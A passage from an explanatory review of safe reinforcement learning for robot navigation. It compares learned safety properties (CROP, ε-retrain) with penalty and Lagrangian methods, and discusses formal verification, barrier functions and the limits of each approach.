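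CROP's cost is also statistically indistinguishable from the multiplier's, but CROP clearly did better on goals, reaching more than twice as many. As in the earlier study, the multiplier's limits came from what the penalty methods had achieved in training.

The cost of 84.9 for hand-written properties is hard to explain. Gaps between the rules would explain a high cost, but not necessarily one this high. It is higher than the cost of PPO with no safety signal in the earlier study, although the robots and training settings differed. In training with fixed obstacles, the violation values of CROP and the hand-written properties ended within 0.09 percentage points of each other. The robot may have got stuck inside obstacles of an unfamiliar shape, where every further step can add to the cost.

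The result provides little evidence about the 2023 method of Marchesini and colleagues, which also used generated properties. Marzari later compared all three versions in training, using 15 hand-written rules. CROP reached the most goals and ended with the fewest collisions. In his thesis, he repeated the test scores from the unfamiliar arena but left out the row for hand-written properties.

### "11,740 fewer collisions"

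The CROP paper reports that, with fixed obstacles, the method's improvement over the fixed penalty maps to 11,740 fewer collisions. This figure is the difference in how many randomly generated sensor readings led the two policies to choose a forbidden action, not a count of crashes. It is based on 200,000 readings, equivalent to 10,000 for each of 20 properties. CROP's violation value was 5.87 percentage points lower at the end of training, and 5.87 per cent of 200,000 is 11,740.

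The number therefore depends on the size of the sample. Marzari's thesis makes the same conversion with three properties and 30,000 readings, so an improvement of 4.5 percentage points becomes 1,350 fewer collisions. With ten times as many readings, the same improvement would become 13,500 fewer. Marchesini and colleagues described the same kind of figure more accurately, as 1,320 and 2,760 fewer "unsafe policy decisions".

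The thesis also reports that, with fixed obstacles, all the methods ended training with similar average costs but different violation values. Marzari concludes that the cost isn't informative enough to show how safely a policy behaves. The result also supports a less favourable interpretation of the violation value, because policies with very different values collided about equally often. Which interpretation is right depends on whether the robot will later encounter the sensor readings on which the policies differ.

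### What verification found

Marchesini and colleagues used the ProVe verifier to compute the violation values of the finished policies. Lower values are better.

| Obstacles and forbidden action | No safety signal | Fixed penalty | Violation value | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, forward | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Fixed, left | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Fixed, right | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
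| Fixed, total | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Moving, forward | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Moving, left | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Moving, right | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Moving, total | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The policies trained on the violation value had the lowest totals, but the multiplier did better on three of the six individual checks, including driving forward in both arenas. The multiplier's total for fixed obstacles appears in the paper as 1.21, although the three entries add up to 1.17. The two methods' totals differ by 0.06 in each arena, while some of the multiplier's entries have standard deviations above 0.1, and one has a standard deviation of 0.35.

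Marzari and colleagues verified the CROP policies on five hand-written rules. Two of these forbid turning while moving forward.

| Obstacles and forbidden action | Fixed penalty | Hand-written properties | CROP | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, forward | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Fixed, right | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Fixed, left | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Fixed, forward and right | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
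| Fixed, forward and left | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Fixed, total | 2.58 | 1.89 | 1.74 | 2.22 |
| Moving, forward | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Moving, right | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Moving, left | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Moving, forward and right | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Moving, forward and left | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Moving, total | 2.17 | 1.83 | 1.66 | 2.03 |

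CROP again had the lowest totals, although the multiplier method followed the rule against turning right more closely in both arenas. The policies trained on hand-written properties did better than CROP on the right-turn and left-turn rules. CROP's lower total is still a good result, because those policies had trained on these rules and CROP had not.

The CROP paper gives its values as percentages, so every policy broke these rules in less than 1 per cent of the region. The earlier paper gives no unit for its table. If those values are fractions, the policies broke some rules in about half of the region, a much worse result for all four methods.

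The policies trained on hand-written properties had the second-lowest violation totals in verification for both arenas, yet had by far the highest cost when they drove in the unfamiliar one. Marzari and colleagues write that a lower violation value maps directly into a lower cost, but their results contradict this for one of the four methods.

### Tighter regions and a robot that stands still

In his thesis, Marzari repeated the verification with three rules and narrower regions. With fixed obstacles, CROP's average violation fell to 1.01 per cent, just below the multiplier's 1.08 per cent and well below the fixed penalty's 2.93 per cent. With moving obstacles, CROP had 0.03 per cent and the multiplier 0.16 per cent. Marzari narrowed the regions using information from the properties CROP had collected, so data from CROP influenced the test.

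On the rule against turning right with fixed obstacles, the multiplier's violation was 0.5 per cent and CROP's was 1.81 per cent. Marzari found that the multiplier's policy tended to keep the robot in place. A robot that stands still obeys every rule that only forbids movements. Doggo's low costs in Safety Gym have the same problem, so verification results need to be read alongside the number of goals reached.

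The thesis also contains evidence that training on costs can improve compliance with rules. In a simulated colonoscopy, a policy steered an endoscope using the brightness of 16 areas of the camera image. Bright areas meant the wall was close, and four rules forbade steering towards them. Marzari compared ordinary PPO with PPO plus a multiplier, where each step of contact with the wall had a cost of 1. He selected 300 well-performing policies for each method and counted how many broke each rule somewhere in that rule's region.

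| Forbidden direction | PPO | PPO with a multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 300 | 221 |
| Down | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |

Three of the policies trained with the multiplier obeyed all four rules, compared with none of the others. Although training never used the rules, limiting average cost led some policies to obey them. This was inefficient, because 297 of the 300 policies broke at least one rule and only verification could identify the three that didn't. The limit was also loose, at 500 steps of contact.

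### More baselines, and accidents during training

Marzari and colleagues reported in a September 2025 journal article that training with the violation value reduces the number of unsafe states the agent encounters. Marzari's thesis gives detailed results under the same title and adds two baselines, RCPO and P3O. RCPO uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalise the reward, while P3O uses a penalty that depends on how far the estimated cost is from the limit.

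In the unfamiliar arena, RCPO reached 4.9 goals at a cost of 2.1, and P3O reached 6.3 goals at a cost of 2.3. Both reached more goals than the ordinary multiplier but fewer than CROP, which reached 8.8. The scores for CROP, the fixed penalty and the ordinary multiplier are identical to the 2023 scores, so they aren't a second measurement.

The violation value was meant to reduce accidents during training, but the learning curves in the thesis only partly support this. With fixed obstacles, CROP reduced collisions more slowly than the other methods but ended with a lower cost. Marzari explains that CROP must encounter different kinds of unsafe behaviour before it has collected enough properties. Whether it reduces the total number of accidents therefore depends on how long training continues after its cost falls below theirs.

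He also tested CROP on three standard tasks, in which a ball, a car and a two-legged running robot (HalfCheetah) had to move forward within safety limits. He reports that CROP gave the best balance of reward and cost, while the multiplier did about as well as the fixed penalty and exceeded its limit in some tasks. Collecting and checking properties added at most about 30 per cent to PPO's training time, similar to the extra time the cost-based methods needed.

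### Restarting training where the agent failed

The region around an accident can be useful even without a violation value. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Donti and colleagues, 2024) introduced ε-retrain, which starts some training runs inside such regions.

The method builds its regions from accidents much as CROP does, but merges them by a different test. For each input, it measures the distance between two regions' intervals as the larger of the gap between their lower ends and the gap between their upper ends. For example, the distance between the intervals 0 to 0.05 and 0.02 to 0.07 is 0.02. The method merges two regions if this distance is within a set threshold for every input. Unlike CROP, it keeps the regions from one run to the next.

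The next run starts in a stored region with probability ε and at an ordinary starting point otherwise. If u is the fraction of training completed, the settings in Marzari's thesis amount to

$$\varepsilon=\max\Big(1-0.5\,\frac{u}{0.75},\ 0.5\Big).$$

Once the store contains a region, almost every early run starts near a past failure. The probability of starting there falls to about 67 per cent halfway through training and stays at 50 per cent for the last quarter. The theory supports lowering ε towards zero so that the agent doesn't get stuck on an unrepresentative set of starting points, but these settings keep it well above zero.

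Marzari and colleagues prove that the mixed starting points preserve a guarantee of TRPO, which uses data from the current policy to estimate how well a new policy would do. With mixed starting points, the error in that estimate is at most

$$\frac{4\alpha^2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big[(1-\varepsilon)k+\varepsilon k'\big],$$

where α bounds the probability that the two policies choose differently in any state, γ is the discount factor, and k and k′ are the largest advantages of any action in runs from ordinary starting points and from stored regions. If k′ is no larger than k, the bound is no worse than the original, so a small enough update still can't reduce the expected reward. The guarantee covers only reward, averaged over the mixed starting points, and says nothing about safety. The paper also acknowledges that the underlying theory doesn't hold for most practical algorithms with neural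 networks.

The experiments tested the method with and without a Lagrange multiplier on four tasks, with 50 training runs per method. Two tasks required a robot, either the one-legged Hopper or HalfCheetah, to run without exceeding a speed limit. The other two were to manage a small power grid within its operating limits and to drive a robot among obstacles. The table shows the fraction of training steps on which agents trained with a multiplier violated their constraint.

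| Task | PPO | PPO with ε-retrain | TRPO | TRPO with ε-retrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Power grid | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Navigation | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The improvement on the two running tasks is large, especially for a method that deliberately returns the agent to difficult situations. Navigation improved only slightly, and safety on the power grid got worse with both algorithms. A grid can respond very differently to similar conditions, so Marzari and colleagues stored exact states there instead of regions. Restarting from an unstable grid increased violations. They report that the agent still learned to manage the grid better than agents trained with the plain Lagrangian methods, which didn't solve the task efficiently.

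All the methods met their cost limits by the end of training. On the running tasks, the plain Lagrangian methods then earned more reward, probably because breaking the speed limit earlier had let them explore more. The safety benefit on those tasks therefore came mainly during training. Accidents during training matter most on physical equipment, but ε-retrain needs a simulator that can put the agent into a chosen state.

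When no multiplier was used, a small deduction from the reward discouraged violations. Adding restarts lowered the cost on the running tasks and on the power grid. In navigation, restarts improved both reward and cost for PPO. TRPO also earned more reward with restarts, but its final cost was slightly lower without them, according to Marzari's thesis.

Formal verification of the navigation policies measured what share of each of three stored regions would lead to a collision. The versions with restarts did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. In one region, restarts lowered the share from 0.59 to 0.22 per cent for PPO but raised it from 0.8 to 1 per cent for TRPO. All three regions came from the training runs of ε-retrain, so the test favoured policies that had trained there.

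ε-retrain works with a multiplier, so an engineer can use both cost limits and collected regions. The limit can set how much cost is acceptable, while the regions determine where the agent practises.

### Trials on real robots

The teams also transferred navigation policies from simulation to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. On the real robot, the 2023 CROP paper compares CROP's policy only with the one trained on hand-written properties. Marzari's thesis adds a comparison with the multiplier. When the way ahead looked clear, the multiplier's policy tended to take the shorter path and often hit the corners of obstacles, while CROP's policy took a longer, safer route.

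In the ε-retrain trial, part of the laser's view was sometimes blocked. The TRPO policy trained without restarts drove straight towards the goal and collided, while the one trained with them went around. These trials show that the policies can run on a physical robot, and they illustrate a plausible failure. But the researchers picked difficult situations and reported the outcomes in videos and descriptions, not as collision rates over many runs.

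### Opponents that were missing

None of these comparisons includes a shield, which Marchesini and colleagues consider impractical for complex tasks. Later work in Marzari's thesis nevertheless adds a component that corrects unsafe actions. It uses sampling to find the parts of regions around past collisions where the policy is likely to behave unsafely, and it adjusts the robot's speed and turning whenever the policy's chosen action would break a safety constraint. Marzari reports no violations during operation with a wheeled robot and an aquatic drone. Unlike training on the violation value, the correction needs a model of how the robot moves.

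The cost-based methods in the navigation studies also all learned from an indicator cost, which the robot received only on collision. The results are therefore evidence that the violation value is more useful than an indicator cost, but not that it is more useful than the graded, distance-based costs that AutoCost and others have proposed. The studies don't test the 2026 refinements of the Lagrangian method, which adapt the multiplier more carefully over time or from state to state.

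The people who developed the property methods also ran these tests and chose the arenas, verification rules and cost limits. Marzari and Marchesini co-wrote both 2023 papers and ε-retrain, all listed on Marzari's *Publications* page, as well as the 2025 journal article. The comparison would be stronger if another team trained each method at several levels of strictness and plotted goals against collisions. This would show whether the multiplier can match the property methods at any limit, which a comparison at one limit cannot.

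## What a learned property leaves out

A policy could obey every property that CROP collected and still cause accidents. Each property forbids one action when the sensor readings fall within certain ranges, and CROP collects it only because the cost signal flagged an accident there. Those ranges may miss part of the danger or include harmless states, and the forbidden action may not have been the mistake that led to the accident.

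### Hazards that the cost never flags

If the simulator checks only for contact, a robot that speeds past a person's foot, missing it by a centimetre, incurs no cost, so CROP collects no property from the near miss. CROP also collects no properties about accidents that never happen in training, so a robot trained in a building without stairs would have none about stairs.

Lagrangian training has the same blind spot because it learns from the same signal. In the ε-retrain paper, Marzari and colleagues list the need for an indicator cost as a limitation and note that safe reinforcement learning researchers commonly assume one. This is a fair answer to advocates of soft costs, but a weaker one to advocates of shields or hand-written properties, which can cover a hazard before the robot encounters it.

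A learned property is also limited to hazards that the policy's inputs reveal. None of the 23 inputs in the CROP experiments shows how an obstacle is moving. A cylinder rolling towards the robot can produce the same readings as one rolling away, so a property has to treat both cases alike. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that moving obstacles make the task partially observable.

### When the mistake came earlier

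CROP forbids the action that the robot took one step before the accident. If the robot has momentum, that action may not be the one that caused the accident. Suppose a delivery cart is travelling towards a wall at 2 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, and its policy makes 20 decisions a second. The cart needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop, but the policy starts braking only 1.5 metres from the wall, so the cart hits the wall at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 1.5) = 1 metre per second.

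The mistake was to keep driving between 2 and 1.5 metres from the wall. That stretch took five decisions, and another 20 followed before the impact. One step before the impact, the cart was five centimetres from the wall and braking, so CROP would create a property that forbids braking close to a wall.

The penalty could then mislead training. Suppose the policy brakes in 90 per cent of the new property's box. If the cart brakes just before a crash, the new property forbids braking and the penalty is 0.9. If a random training action makes the cart keep driving instead, the property forbids driving on and the penalty is only 0.1. When every action ends in a crash, the penalty is lowest for the action the policy chooses least often.

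This problem probably matters little in the published navigation tests, where a small, slow robot can usually avoid a fixed obstacle even at the last step. Training also passes the penalty back to earlier decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty at impact keeps 78 per cent of its weight 25 decisions earlier, which is the last point at which the cart could have stopped in time. The policy can therefore learn to brake sooner, but it could also learn this from a fixed penalty for each collision.

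Moving obstacles can cause a similar error even without momentum. If a cylinder rolls into a stationary robot, CROP creates a property against standing still. Marchesini and colleagues concede that their generated properties do not handle states in which several actions are unsafe. If accidents produce properties against all six of the robot's actions in the same box, the six violation values always add up to 1, because the policy chooses exactly one action for each input. Their average is then one sixth whatever the policy does, so it gives training no information.

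Restarting the agent near the accident, as ε-retrain does, would not help the cart either, because no action would avoid the wall once the cart is five centimetres away and moving at about 1 metre per second. A better method would restart the cart from the last state in which it could still stop in time, but finding that state requires a model of the cart or a learned estimate such as a feasibility function.

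### How merging takes in untested states

When CROP merges two properties, the new box stretches from the lowest to the highest bound for each input. If two equal boxes touch only at a corner, every side of the merged box is twice as long as before. With n inputs, the two original boxes fill

$$\frac{2}{2^{n}}=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

of the merged box. This is half of it with 2 inputs, but only about one part in four million with the 23 inputs of the CROP robot. In the rest of the box, CROP assumes that the action is dangerous without having any accident there as evidence.

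CROP's similarity rule should prevent bad merges, but it can fail even for the readings that matter most. For example, boxes could be 0.05 wide, with a similarity threshold of 0.1 and a dangerous range from 0 to 0.09. In one accident, the interval for the front reading is 0 to 0.05. In another, where the robot clips an obstacle with its side, it is 0.15 to 0.20. The gap between these intervals is 0.1, which does not exceed the threshold, so if no other reading separates the two properties, the merged interval is 0 to 0.20 and extends beyond the dangerous range.

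This interval no longer lies inside the dangerous range. Suppose the robot clips something again, this time with a front interval of 0.80 to 0.85. That interval is also outside the dangerous range, so the rule ignores the front reading. Unless another reading distinguishes the properties, they merge into one that forbids driving forward with a front reading anywhere from 0 to 0.85, which includes situations where the way ahead is almost clear.

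Such a property lasts only until the end of the episode, when CROP empties its store. It will often make the robot too cautious rather than reckless, but CROP's robots did not seem overly cautious, since they reached at least as many goals as the others in the unfamiliar arena. ε-retrain has a stricter rule for merging, which requires two regions to be similar in every input. A single merge therefore cannot stretch an interval by more than the threshold, but a series of merges can.

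### What the designer still supplies

CROP replaces hand-written rules with a few settings: the initial size of the box, the similarity threshold and the range of dangerous readings. Marzari and colleagues describe the initial size as an arbitrary small value that merging will adjust. But the first accident of each episode has nothing to merge with, so its penalty depends on the initial box alone. If that box is tiny, the penalty is almost always 0 or 1, much like an indicator cost.

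Even with these few settings, in a comparison with fixed obstacles, CROP used many more properties than a method with five hand-written rules. CROP's number of properties tended to rise towards the end of training, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to borderline situations that are hard to discover with hand-written rules.

ε-retrain does without the dangerous range, but this makes it harder to recognise similar accidents. Its similarity test treats the goal's position like any other input. Two head-on collisions with the same obstacle therefore produce separate regions if the goal was on the left in one and on the right in the other, although driving forward was equally dangerous in both. The designer's knowledge of which readings matter is what allows CROP to ignore the goal.

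### When a box does not fit the danger

Collected properties rest on the assumption that an action that caused one accident is also dangerous in nearby states. Marzari and colleagues list this as a limitation of ε-retrain. The assumption fails for the power grid, so they stored exact states there. ε-retrain can still restart the agent from an exact state, but the violation value can then only be 0 or 1, because the box contains a single state. The violation value is therefore more informative than an indicator cost only where nearby states are similarly dangerous.

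When controls are continuous, it is unclear which actions to forbid after an accident. If the decimal match in the drone test of Marchesini and colleagues was to one decimal place, an accident at a speed of 0.52 would forbid only speeds that round to 0.5, and a policy could comply by speeding up to 0.56. When Marzari and colleagues verified the ε-retrain navigation policies, they more sensibly required the policy not to exceed the lowest speeds that would cause a collision. This rules out all higher speeds, but somebody has to work out the threshold for each region.

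The other half of the property, the box of inputs, is hard to define for camera images. A box around an image covers only noise in a single view, and merging boxes with thousands of inputs would include even more untested states. Marchesini and colleagues leave images to further research. An engineer can sometimes reduce the image to a few meaningful numbers, as Marzari did with 16 brightness values in his simulated colonoscopy.

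### What a proof about one decision covers

In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues call formal verification of a safety property a step-wise check because it covers individual decisions but not what happens afterwards.

The delivery cart's policy obeys the rule "within 1.5 metres of the wall, always brake" at every distance and speed, so a verifier could prove that the rule holds. The cart still hits the wall if it is moving at 2 metres per second when it comes within 1.5 metres.

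A whole-run check determines whether any run from a given set of states ends in a collision. Suppose the set contains every speed up to 2 metres per second at a distance of 3 metres. Since the policy brakes 1.5 metres from the wall, the cart crashes at any speed above √(2 × 1 × 1.5), or about 1.73 metres per second. This result depends on the model of the brakes. On a wet floor where they are half as strong, the cart crashes at any speed above about 1.22 metres per second, and a proof that assumed a dry floor would not apply.

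Whole-run checks also scale badly. A verifier usually cannot track the set of reachable states exactly, so it encloses it in a larger, simpler set and carries the excess into the next step. If each step made the set 5 per cent too wide, after 100 steps it would be about 130 times its true width, and the verifier would report collisions that cannot happen. Splitting the starting set into pieces reduces the excess but multiplies the computation. According to the survey, scalability is the main obstacle to whole-run verification, and the field has no standard benchmarks for it.

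Even for single decisions, exact answers can take a long time to compute. In one comparison in the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the unsafe inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network. The sampling method ε-ProVe took 0.65 seconds and found about 90 per cent of the unsafe region. On three other control tasks, it found between 76 and 85 per cent.

Sampling can also make whole-run guarantees more practical. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) finds high-confidence upper and lower bounds on how often a policy breaks its safety constraints, because calculating the exact rate would require going through every possible run. It also finds the region of states in which each bound applies. Training then uses the difference between the two regions to make the policy more robust. The bounds apply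 to the policy at one point in training, so they would need recalculating once the policy changes.

### Scoring a policy on its own training signal

The 2023 study by Marchesini and colleagues used hand-written rules for its final verification. Those rules had also helped to set the penalty for the policies trained on the violation value, while the other policies had never trained on them. A low score for the first group therefore shows that training achieved its immediate aim, which is weaker evidence than a low score on rules they had not trained on. The rule against driving forward covers front readings up to 0.05, so a policy could score perfectly and still drive forward at a reading of 0.06.

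If a rule states exactly what the designer wants, it makes sense to train on it and then verify it. The verifier covers the whole box, so a policy cannot do well just because training sampled convenient points. But treating the violation value as a substitute for collisions is a problem, because the results for hand-written rules in the CROP experiments contradict that assumption.

Both 2023 studies also reported violation figures for driving in the unfamiliar arena, and these follow the cost closely. The policies that Marchesini and colleagues trained on the violation value had a cost of 17.9 and a violation figure of 18.8. The policies trained on hand-written rules in the CROP study had a cost of 84.9 and a violation figure of 79.7. Neither study gives a unit for the violation figures. If they are totals of the values computed after each unsafe event, they rise automatically with the number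 of accidents, and their closeness to the cost is little evidence that the violation value predicts accidents.

A fairer test would count collisions in new arenas and verify every policy on rules that none of the methods had used in training.

### Repair based on whole runs

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a method that avoids blaming the last action. They look for counterexamples, which are starting states from which the policy eventually causes an accident. Let c(s) be a measure of safety that is negative in unsafe states. The value of a starting state s₀ is the worst moment of the run that follows:

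$$V(s_0)=\min_{0\le t\le T} c(s_t),$$

where T is the length of the run and the current policy chooses every action. For the cart, c can be the distance left before the wall. If it starts 3 metres away at 2 metres per second, it would come to rest half a metre beyond the wall's position, so V is −0.5 and the start is a counterexample. A feasibility function would classify the same start as safe, since a better policy could stop in time.

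Adjusting the policy to raise V directly is hard. The network acts at every step, so the effect of a small change can grow out of control over a long run, and each check requires a simulation. Boetius and Leue therefore train a second network, called a safety critic, to predict V from the starting state.

The repair algorithm begins by searching for counterexamples. It first trains the critic until it predicts a negative value for each one. It then changes the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the critic's predictions at zero or above. The new policy may only have exploited an error in the critic, so the algorithm simulates the runs again and repeats both updates if any still fail. Once none fail, it searches for new counterexamples. For the cart, a successful repair would make the policy brake earlier, whereas CROP's property would penalise the braking just before the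 impact.

If the search can find every counterexample and the procedure finishes, the repaired policy is safe from every starting state. But the procedure may never finish, because after an update the critic may no longer recognise the old policy's failures, and the next update could bring that policy back. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this. Their method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and someone still has to define which states are unsafe. A full guarantee also requires whole-run verification, which scales poorly. Boetius and Leue leave experiments to future work.

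### Policies with memory

A policy that remembers earlier readings can detect whether an obstacle is approaching. Such a policy is usually a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next. The same current sensor readings can lead to different actions, depending on what happened before. A verifier could put an interval around each number in the hidden state, but the resulting box would contain many combinations of values that no real history produces.

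*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents a method called RNN-ProVe. It records which hidden states occur in each situation during training and uses the records to train a classifier of realistic hidden states. It then draws hidden states at random, keeps those the classifier accepts, and measures how often the policy chooses an undesired action.

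They tested ten policies on each of several grids, where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The table shows the average share of hidden states that led to an undesired action. The slow method in the second column calculates this share from bounds on the network's outputs.

| Grid | Slow method | Random hidden states, no classifier | RNN-ProVe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 1.44% | 23.87% | 1.42% |
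| 8 × 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% |
| 16 × 16 | no result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% |

Without the classifier, most of the apparent failures on the smallest grid came from hidden states that could not occur. On the 8 × 8 grid, RNN-ProVe took about 0.02 seconds, while the slow method took more than 17 minutes. The comparison on the smallest grid is the most convincing because the slow method used an exact list of possible hidden states there, but on the 8 × 8 grid it relied on the same learned classifier as RNN-ProVe.

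For the largest grid, Marzari and Marchesini give a maximum error of 2.61 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, but this bound may be too low. It adds the classifier's 1.64 per cent error rate to the sampling error. But the classifier accepted only about 13 per cent of the random hidden states. If it wrongly accepted 1.64 per cent of all the random states, about 13 per cent of the accepted states would be errors, and the estimate could be wrong by far more than 2.61 points.

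RNN-ProVe so far works only with discrete states, actions and observations, and it needs very large samples if violations are rare. Its results also depend on how many of the possible histories the agent experienced in training. It adds memory to the step-wise check but still does not check whole runs.

Marzari and Marchesini also tested pairs of agents that had to push a box together. The method reports only the violation share of the worst agent, which can understate the risk to the team. If two agents each fail in 1.7 per cent of cases, independently of each other, at least one fails in about 3.4 per cent.

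### Barrier functions built from unsafe regions

The component in Marzari's thesis that corrects unsafe actions during operation uses the approach from *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025). Training records the states and actions that led to collisions. After training, the designer defines a property around each one, and ε-ProVe maps the parts of that property's region where the policy still behaves unsafely. The rest of these regions forms the safe set.

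A barrier function h is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. Here it is

$$h=\lVert p-p_{\text{obs}}\rVert^2-d_{\text{safe}}^2,$$

where p is the robot's position, p_obs the position of a detected obstacle and d_safe the required clearance. The controller makes the smallest change to the policy's chosen speeds that satisfies

$$\dot h+\alpha h\ge 0,$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α a positive constant. Suppose the clearance is 0.3 metres and α is 1 per second. A robot heading straight for an obstacle may approach at up to about 0.46 metres per second from 1 metre away, but at only 0.16 metres per second from half a metre away. The correction therefore starts well before the last step.

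Marzari and colleagues applied the correction to policies trained with PPO alone, with a fixed penalty, or with a multiplier under a cost limit of zero. In simulations with a wheeled robot and an aquatic drone, all three types of policy collided without the correction, but none did in 100 test runs with it. More runs also reached the goal, partly because the correction freed robots that had become stuck, sometimes in open space.

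In trials on a real wheeled robot, the multiplier's policies collided in 24.9 per cent of runs without the correction and in none with it, while the success rate rose from 72.7 to 100 per cent. These figures are averages over ten runs, and ten runs without a collision are statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26 per cent.

The theory is less complete than these results suggest. The proof that the safe set is valid covers only the set's shape, but a barrier function also requires that, from every point in the set, the robot has some control that keeps it inside. The formula for the clearance also looks wrong as printed, because the required clearance grows with the robot's distance from the unsafe area. At 2 metres from the centre of an unsafe area, the robot would have to stay at least 4 metres from every obstacle.

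The mapping of unsafe regions may also be incomplete. Marzari and colleagues argue that labelling a safe area unsafe is acceptable, but not the reverse. Yet their method treats as safe any area that ε-ProVe does not identify as unsafe, and in the survey's tests ε-ProVe missed between 10 and 24 per cent of the unsafe region. The laser gives further protection, because the barrier function also applies to obstacles that the robot detects while driving. The tests do not show how many of the avoided collisions depended on the mapped regions and how many on the laser alone.
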